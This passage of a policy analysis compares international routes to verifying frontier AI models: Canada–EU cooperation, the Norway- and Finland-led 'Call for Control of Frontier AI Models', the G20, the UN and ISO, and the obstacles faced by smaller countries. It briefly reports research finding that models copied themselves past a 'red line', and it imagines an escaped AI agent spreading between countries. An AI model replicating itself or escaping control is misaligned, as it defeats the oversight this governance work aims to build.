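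The summit launched an "Alliance for the Future". Canada joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful computers, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the European Union also promise to bring their standards closer, coordinate in the G7 and G20, and work together on the infrastructure behind AI, including computing, data and models.

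More computing power would help Canadian and European laboratories run their own tests, but it would not give them access to unreleased American models. Canada also plans to become the EU's first "Associate Member", and the two sides will work out what this means over the coming months. If membership covered the AI Act, Canada might gain a share in the Commission's legal powers over developers, though neither side has announced this.

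### The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

Norway and Finland led the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Paris Call names among the efforts it builds on. The text appeared on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the list, which also included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 28 October, 29 countries and the Commission had backed it, according to Bello.

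The signatories ask for three things:

- companies should have safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together when a model crosses a threshold of ability.

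The Call is more ambitious than the Paris Call because it asks for compulsory testing without the qualifier "as appropriate" and includes verification in a concrete proposal. But it is weaker in that its signatories mostly ask others to act. They promise no money, and UN members need only "explore" the institution.

The thresholds are the hardest part. Someone would have to define a dangerous level of ability, measure it and find out that a model had reached it. Bello gives examples of the difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met its weapons threshold on "a very literal reading", but judged that the model did not pose the level of risk the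 threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. If an institution met only when a model crossed a threshold set by companies, it might never meet.

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted the absence of the United States and China. Without those two countries, the signatories cannot make the most important developers accept testing at home, but they have some influence over where developers operate. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could make inspection a condition of hosting the very large data centres that American companies are building there.

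Britain, the next G20 chair, may carry some of these ideas into the G20. On 12 November it agreed with Norway, one of the two leaders of the Call for Control, to look for ways their initiatives could support each other in international forums, standards and training. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Call.

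### The routes compared

| Route | Members | United States and China | Legal force | Access to models | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 69 countries and the EU | United States only | None | None | None |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | None | None | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to all UN members | China supports them; the United States voted against the panel's membership | None | None of their own | None |
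| ISO and IEC | National standards organisations | Both | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires a standard | Auditors mainly see procedures and records | Auditors can check certified organisations |
| Canada–EU cooperation | Canada and the EU | Neither | Trade agreements bind; plans on AI safety do not | The Commission can demand it under EU law; Canada cannot | The Commission's own powers, for EU law only |
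| Call for Control | 29 countries and the European Commission | Neither among the first signatories | None | Asks for access for evaluators | Asks UN members to explore an institution for it |

No forum that includes both the United States and China has a right to examine AI models. Only the European Commission has a legal right of access, which it can apply to American companies because they want to sell in Europe. Most countries' markets are too small for them to copy this approach alone.

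### Obstacles for countries without a frontier developer

A government that did not help write a rule may doubt that the rule serves its interests. When G7 digital ministers met on 20 October, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only the discussion of young people's safety, 春夏冬 reports. The G7 members and the OECD discussed the security of frontier models without them. There are decent reasons to keep such talks small, especially when they involve unpublished weaknesses. But Kenya and South Korea already belong to the International Network, so they had relevant experience to offer.

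Trained evaluators are scarce even in rich countries. The Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America or South Asia. A country without evaluators can't easily tell from a report whether a test was any good. It may also miss problems that matter locally, since safeguards varied between languages in the Network's exercises. Sending a few officials to London or Singapore for training would help, though companies could then hire them away at much higher salaries.

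Dependence on foreign models is harder to fix. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about 5 percent for everyone else. Uppsala University (2026), summarising a memo, says a country can either adopt foreign systems and risk losing access, or limit their use and fall behind economically and militarily.

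This dependence also discourages a country from checking its suppliers. Suppose Kenya's hospitals used an American model and its regulator found a serious fault. The regulator would have to weigh a public warning against the chance that the developer or the American government would restrict the service. The American order in June showed that even allies could lose access within days.

The memo proposes a third option, in which mid-sized economies pool their computing, energy, data and talent to build frontier models together. The full report, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), states that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes people born in, say, France who now work in California. According to the report, the partners would also probably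 need much more investment to keep up with the frontier. If they succeeded, their own inspectors could examine the resulting model from the start, but they would gain no new access to anyone else's models. Countries with little money or computing to contribute might merely exchange an American supplier for a European one.

The benefit of joining a verification scheme is also uncertain. A member would have to pay officials, pass laws and perhaps admit reviewers, and in return might get earlier warnings about dangerous models. But if the organisers published those warnings, countries could get them without joining. If only members received them, an escaped AI agent could damage an unwarned country and then spread from there. A sensible scheme would share urgent alerts with every country and offer members other benefits, such as training, testing or more reliable access to models.

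### What invited countries want and what they have been offered

Kenya has taken the clearest position among the countries invited in October. President William Ruto signed the Call for Control, endorsing mandatory testing and an institution that could enable verification. The Call for Control also asks governments not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which was probably important in attracting African signatures.

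India has put more weight on access and practical use. The AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 covered much more than safety, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. India is not among the first signatories of the Call for Control. Its experience with missile controls may make it wary of joining a regime after others have set the rules.

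Brazil wants the UN to lead global AI governance. When it hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, the leaders, including those of India and South Africa, called in a statement for global AI governance with the UN at its centre. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. A UN-led approach is closer to China's position than to the G7's, but it does not rule out verification, since a UN body could send inspectors, as the IAEA does.

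The incentives are mostly general. Japan has promised to work with developing countries on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, 春夏冬 reports, but has not made the help conditional on any check. The fund that G7 leaders backed at Kananaskis depends on interested members. The Call for Control promises expertise and trusted evaluation to every region without naming a budget. The United States has a programme to promote its AI exports, and China offers models that no foreign government can switch off once a user has downloaded them.

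The Chinese offer is probably the most attractive to a government that mainly fears losing access to AI models. To compete, the G7 could promise countries that accept peer review that no member would cut off access for their hospitals, power companies or other essential services without notice. Only the United States could make that promise credible for most frontier models, and it has not offered it even to the rest of the G7.
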